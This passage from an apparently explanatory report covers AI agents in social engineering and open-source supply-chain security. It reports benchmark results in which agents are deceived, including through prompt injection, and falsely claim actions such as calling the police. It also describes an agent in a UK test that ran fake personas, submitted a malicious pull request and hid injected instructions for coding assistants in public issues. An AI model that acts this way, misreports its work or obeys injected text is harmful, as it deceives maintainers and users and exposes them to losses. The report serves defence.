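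The table gives some of the Chinese results. The third column shows the success rate when the attacker also used prompt injection. "Claims checked" is the share of the attacker's checkable claims that the agent verified with its tools. "Invented actions" counts how often the agent falsely claimed to have done something, such as calling the police.

| Agent | Attack success | With prompt injection | Claims checked | Invented actions |
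|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | 13.8% | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 9.5% | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 with safety instructions | 0.6% | 45.0% | 15.8% | 52 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 195 |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 56.2% | 15.3% | 187 |
| GLM-5 with safety instructions | 36.9% | 50.0% | 31.8% | 221 |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 31.6% | 246 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | 9.9% | 120 |
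| Qwen3-8B after special training | 38.8% | 51.3% | 24.7% | 37 |

A low attack success rate doesn't always mean that a model has good judgement. With safety instructions, GPT-5.4 was almost immune to ordinary deception, but it also refused 55% of genuine requests in a separate test. The Qwen model trained against an attacker that kept changing its methods refused only 5% of them. Opus 4.6 became safer when the attacker added prompt injection, apparently because the hidden instructions made it more cautious.

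Attacks succeeded much more often in tasks where the agent had no way to confirm a story. He et al. conclude that having a way to confirm it is the main defence. But the attacker also knew much more about the user in those tasks, and the 11 models checked only about 15% of claims on average, so the attacker's knowledge may explain part of the rise. In some of the hardest tasks, trying to confirm the false story made the agent more confident in it, because the family member it contacted was secretly working with the attacker.

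*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) measured detection and compliance separately, because an agent can miss a phishing email without doing any harm. The agent received one email at a time and chose an action. Reporting, archiving, ignoring or unsubscribing counted as detection. Clicking a link, giving information or drafting an unsafe reply counted as compliance, and replying with a harmless question counted as neither.

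All six agents in the first test handled old phishing emails from public collections perfectly. The researchers then had a model use each agent's responses to improve its phishing emails, and four of the six began to miss many of them. Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi-K2.5 also complied often, while GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 complied less often. In a further test with nine other agents, four detected less than 10% of the emails and complied with more than 45%, while the other five did much better.

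Most of the rates in the detailed results are multiples of one twelfth, which suggests that each test used about 12 phishing emails, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The test scored the actions agents chose and the replies they drafted, but nothing was sent. Even so, the results show that a perfect score on old phishing emails is weak evidence of safety. The agents, too, were better at spotting urgent demands from authority than requests that seemed to continue ordinary work.

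Defences that don't depend on noticing the deception can also protect agents. In some SEA tasks, an agent opened a phishing page, fetched the user's real password from a password manager and typed it in. With a passkey, the agent would have had nothing to give the fake page. Some attackers started with a request for ¥50 and worked up to more than ¥3,000, while the agent judged each payment separately. A limit on the total would have stopped this. In one group of tasks, the agent had its own allowance of $100,000 a day, and 69.4% of the losses came from that money. An allowance of $100 would have capped losses from the allowance at $100 a day.

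## Protecting open-source projects

An agent can manufacture endorsements, friendliness and a history of useful contributions, so maintainers should judge a stranger's pull request by its code. Judging the code was enough in the UK test, but AISI warns that in several cases the attack failed only narrowly, because people were vigilant and not because of a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. Projects and package registries can add technical barriers, though each stops only some attacks.

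### Reviewing the change instead of the contributor

The pull request to myNetwork contained a working bug fix, so a reviewer who checked only whether the bug was gone would have found nothing wrong. A careful reviewer also asks what every other part of the change is for. If the contributor can't explain a part, the maintainer can ask for a smaller change without it.

Some changes should have a second reviewer, such as those that affect installation, the release process or files that people can't easily read. The second reviewer has to be someone the project already knows, because a second opinion from a fake persona, like the one "Lena Brandt" offered, is worthless.

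In the XZ case, Jia Tan hid part of the backdoor in files that looked like test data. A second reviewer could have asked how Jia Tan had made the files, but the project had almost no one else who could review them. Requiring a second review wouldn't have stopped the axios attackers, because they published their versions directly.

Anyone who runs a stranger's code should isolate it, as Demir did, and keep passwords and keys out of its reach.

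Projects can also run outsiders' code without meaning to. Many have automated jobs that build and test each pull request. If such a job can reach the project's credentials, an attacker can steal them without persuading anyone. In June 2026, GitHub stopped the most commonly exploited kinds of job from loading outsiders' code unless the project opts in.

### Limits on newcomers

GitHub has also given projects more control over who can contribute. Since February 2026, projects have been able to restrict pull requests to collaborators or turn them off, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026). In June, GitHub added a cap on how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once, and then an option to let only collaborators open issues, which are public posts where people report bugs.

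These limits are mainly a response to volume. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* reports that developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and now merge more than 90 million a month, while reviewing one still takes a person about as long as before. Maintainers of AutoGPT and Homebrew say in the post that the limits help them cope. GitHub chose these testimonials and gives no figures for how well the limits work.

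A cap on pull requests does little against a targeted attack, because the attacker may need only one, as miraholt31 did with myNetwork. GitHub plans to exempt contributors from the cap automatically if, for example, they have an old account or an earlier accepted change. That would save maintainers work, but it would also have exempted Jia Tan, who met both conditions.

Vouching relies on people's judgement instead. Willison (2026) describes Vouch, a system by the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto that lets people contribute only after a trusted contributor has vouched for them. Contributors can also "denounce" someone to block them. Each project decides what a person must do to earn a vouch. A strict project would probably have kept out miraholt31, a new account that nobody knew, but almost any project would have vouched for Jia Tan after two years of useful work.

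Projects can also accept each other's lists, as It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* explains. This spares honest contributors from starting again at every project, but it also spreads mistakes. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of 50 projects has an independent 1% chance of vouching for a particular fake persona. The chance that at least one of them does is about 39%:

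1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

If all 50 trust each other's lists completely, that one mistake lets the persona into all of them. Requiring vouches from two projects would reduce the risk, as long as the second doesn't copy the first.

### What GitHub and the registries have changed

GitHub owns npm, so it controls both the site where many projects develop their code and the registry that distributes much of it. The table lists the main changes to how packages reach their users.

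| Date | Change | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | npm accepts releases straight from an approved build job | Publishing with a stolen long-lived key |
| May 2026 | npm can hold a release until a maintainer approves it with a second login check | Publishing from a hijacked build job |
| June 2026 | npm freezes important accounts for 72 hours after an email change or the use of a recovery code | Taking over an account and publishing at once |
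| July 2026 | npm stops running packages' installation scripts unless the user approves them | Infecting a computer during installation |
| July 2026 | GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, waits three days by default | Spreading a bad release within hours |
| July 2026 | PyPI refuses new files for releases older than 14 days | Adding malware to an old, trusted release |
| October 2026 | GitHub previews a firewall that blocks suspicious npm packages | Installing new or known malicious packages |

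Dates for these changes are much easier to find than measurements of their effects. GitHub's July summary of its changes doesn't include a count of the attacks they have prevented. SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026) notes that no confirmed attack on PyPI had used the route that the 14-day rule closes, so a fall in confirmed attacks can't be used to test the rule.

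### Publishing from a verified build

Traditionally, a maintainer built a package on their own computer and uploaded it with a secret key. Anyone who stole the key could upload their own version. With trusted publishing, the maintainer tells the registry which automated build job may publish the package. The job gets a credential that expires quickly, so there is no long-lived key to steal. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) announced trusted publishing for npm. The registry can also publish an attestation, a signed record of which code and build job produced the file.

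By the end of 2025, more than 50,000 PyPI projects used trusted publishing, according to PyPI (2025). Trusted publishing accounted for over 20% of the year's uploads, and 17% of uploads included an attestation. These figures don't measure how many attacks the system stops.

A verified build would have made the XZ attack harder. Part of the backdoor was only in the release files that Jia Tan had packaged, so anyone reading the project's public code would have missed it. An automated build from the public code would have forced Jia Tan to put that part where others could see it. But a verified build's attestation only shows where a package came from and doesn't show that it is safe. If the maintainer of myNetwork had accepted the malicious change, a verified build would have published the malware with a genuine attestation.

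The approval step that npm added in May 2026 puts a person back into the release process. Since September, a maintainer can approve a waiting release only after a malware scan has finished, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). Approval from a separate device might have stopped the axios attackers, who controlled the maintainer's computer, but not Jia Tan, who could have approved the release personally.

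### Waiting before installing a new release

Most known malicious releases of popular packages stay available for only hours or days. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package managers need to cool down*, cites developer William Woodruff's review of ten supply-chain attacks, eight of which had a window of less than a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a September 2025 attack on packages with more than two billion combined weekly downloads, where the malicious versions were available for about two hours. Waiting three days to install new releases would have protected users from that attack and from the malicious axios versions, but not from the XZ backdoor, which went unnoticed for five weeks.

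Few projects used a delay when they had to turn it on themselves. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. Of these, 135 (9%) adopted the delay in its first ten months. Among the 75 adoptions made purely for security, 43 followed a warning from an automated checking tool. Developers seem to respond to prompts from their tools, which supports GitHub's later decision to make the delay automatic.

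The blogger insanitybit (2025), in *On dependency cooldowns*, objects that malware may take longer to detect than it has in the past if everyone waits before installing new releases. If people discover malware only because somebody installs it, making everyone wait just postpones the discovery. Security companies' scanners and researchers don't wait, so they would still catch some malware, but it was users who spotted the malicious axios versions. Nobody can tell from past attacks how long such a release would go undetected if most users waited.

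Delays also hold back fixes. *YUL* (2026) warns that outdated packages leave projects exposed to known flaws, and that a delay makes this worse. Dependabot therefore exempts security updates, but a fix not labelled as one still waits three days.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

A proof of personhood shows a website that an account belongs to a distinct human without revealing who that person is. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) requires such systems to limit each person to one credential per issuer and to prevent anyone from linking the person's activity on different sites, even if the sites and the issuer share their records.

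The issuer, which might be a tax office, first checks the person in some way that involves the offline world, such as an appointment. In a typical design, the person's phone then holds a secret key k that the issuer never sees. When the person signs up to a site s, the phone calculates a pseudonym

P = H(k, s)

where H is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the site that P comes from a valid credential without revealing k. If the same person tries to open a second account, the phone produces the same P and the site can refuse. On another site, the same person has a different P.

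If GitHub had required this, the agent in the UK test would have needed credentials from two real people to run miraholt31 and "Lena Brandt" together. A ban would also have lasted, because the same credential couldn't open a replacement account. Jia Tan could still have passed with a single credential, because a spy can get one like anyone else. The proof shows only that a person opened the account, and that person can let an agent write everything afterwards.

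The most obvious objection concerns privacy. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that people may speak less freely if they fear their posts could be traced to them, even if the mathematics prevents it. The credential also doesn't stop ordinary online tracking. They reply that issuers should store as little data as possible and submit to audits, and that without the credential, websites might demand full identity documents, which would be worse for privacy.

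Such a system could also exclude people. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and a hostile government could deny credentials to its critics. It would help to have several issuers, including some that don't rely on government documents. Projects could also make the credential optional, but then attackers could skip it too, and honest people without one might face more suspicion.

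People can also sell or lend their credentials. Idena verified people by having them all take a test at the same time, but some users rented their keys to "puppeteers", according to *Clear Human Web* (2026). One response is to check that the credential's owner is present. World ID enrols people by scanning their irises. *BioBind* (2026) describes draft World ID designs that match the user's face again and tie the result to the credential. In one design, software in the cloud processes the face image, which raises the privacy objection again. An owner could also accept a fee to do the face check for someone else.

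If a credential is stolen, its owner needs a way to cancel it and get a replacement. Adler and colleagues point out that if this is too easy, one person could collect several credentials.

Even rented credentials would raise an attacker's costs. If each credential cost $50, an attacker who used four new personas on each of 50 projects would pay $10,000, which might deter a petty criminal but not a government.

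The Linux kernel project already requires two existing developers to vouch for a newcomer by signing their cryptographic key. *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, from the Linux Foundation's LF Decentralized Trust, identifies two problems with this system. The network of relationships has to be public, and one person maintains the keys by hand. LF Decentralized Trust wants to combine personhood credentials with private records of who trusts whom. In *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) proposed this for the kernel at a conference in October and called the system ready to adopt. But they helped develop it, and a working demonstration doesn't show how well it would work if people rented out their credentials.

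### Coding assistants that read public issues

Anyone can write in a public issue, so a coding assistant that reads one is reading text from strangers. Gooding reports that the agent in the UK test hid its prompt injection where an assistant would read it but a person viewing the page wouldn't see it, and that it addressed three popular assistants by name.

A maintainer can tell the assistant to ignore instructions in issues, but it may still follow them, so it is safer to limit what the assistant can do. An assistant that sorts bug reports can work without permission to run commands, change code or use the project's credentials. The maintainer can read its summary and then give a separate coding session a task in their own words. Passing the summary on automatically would be risky, because it might contain the attacker's instruction.

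If an assistant has to run code from an issue, it should do so on a disposable machine. That machine shouldn't have both secrets and unrestricted internet access, because an attacker needs both to steal anything. Asking the maintainer to approve each command also helps, unless there are so many requests that the maintainer stops reading them.

Assistants also install packages, sometimes without asking the user. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a harmless add-on passed review but always fetched the newest version of another package, which an attacker could later replace with malware. Specifying an exact version prevents this and takes almost no effort. The firewall that GitHub previewed in October can also stop coding assistants from installing very new packages. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Launches npm Firewall to Block Malicious Packages Before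 Installation* (2026), the default minimum age is one day.

### Who pays

Code review takes the most time, and volunteers do most of it. Suppose a project receives 20 pull requests a month and each takes half an hour to review, for a total of ten hours. Requiring a second reviewer for every change adds another ten hours, but requiring one only for the two most sensitive changes adds one. A project with a single maintainer can't require a second reviewer unless someone else offers time, and the attacker in the XZ case exploited that need for help.

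Automatic protections require much less work from volunteers. Maintainers don't have to do anything when a registry scans every release or an update tool waits three days. The new firewall is available only to customers of GitHub's enterprise service, so it protects companies that use open-source packages but doesn't help volunteers review changes. Those companies could pay maintainers or lend them experienced reviewers, since they benefit from the maintainers' work.

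Strict entry rules shift some of the burden to newcomers. Visual Studio Magazine quotes a developer who called the February pull request controls "anti-OSS" (against open-source software) and warned that they would "gatekeep new members". Others replied that the controls are optional and that maintainers could always refuse contributions. Both points are fair, but a project that turns away strangers also loses their help. If myNetwork had let only known contributors comment, Demir couldn't have posted his warning.
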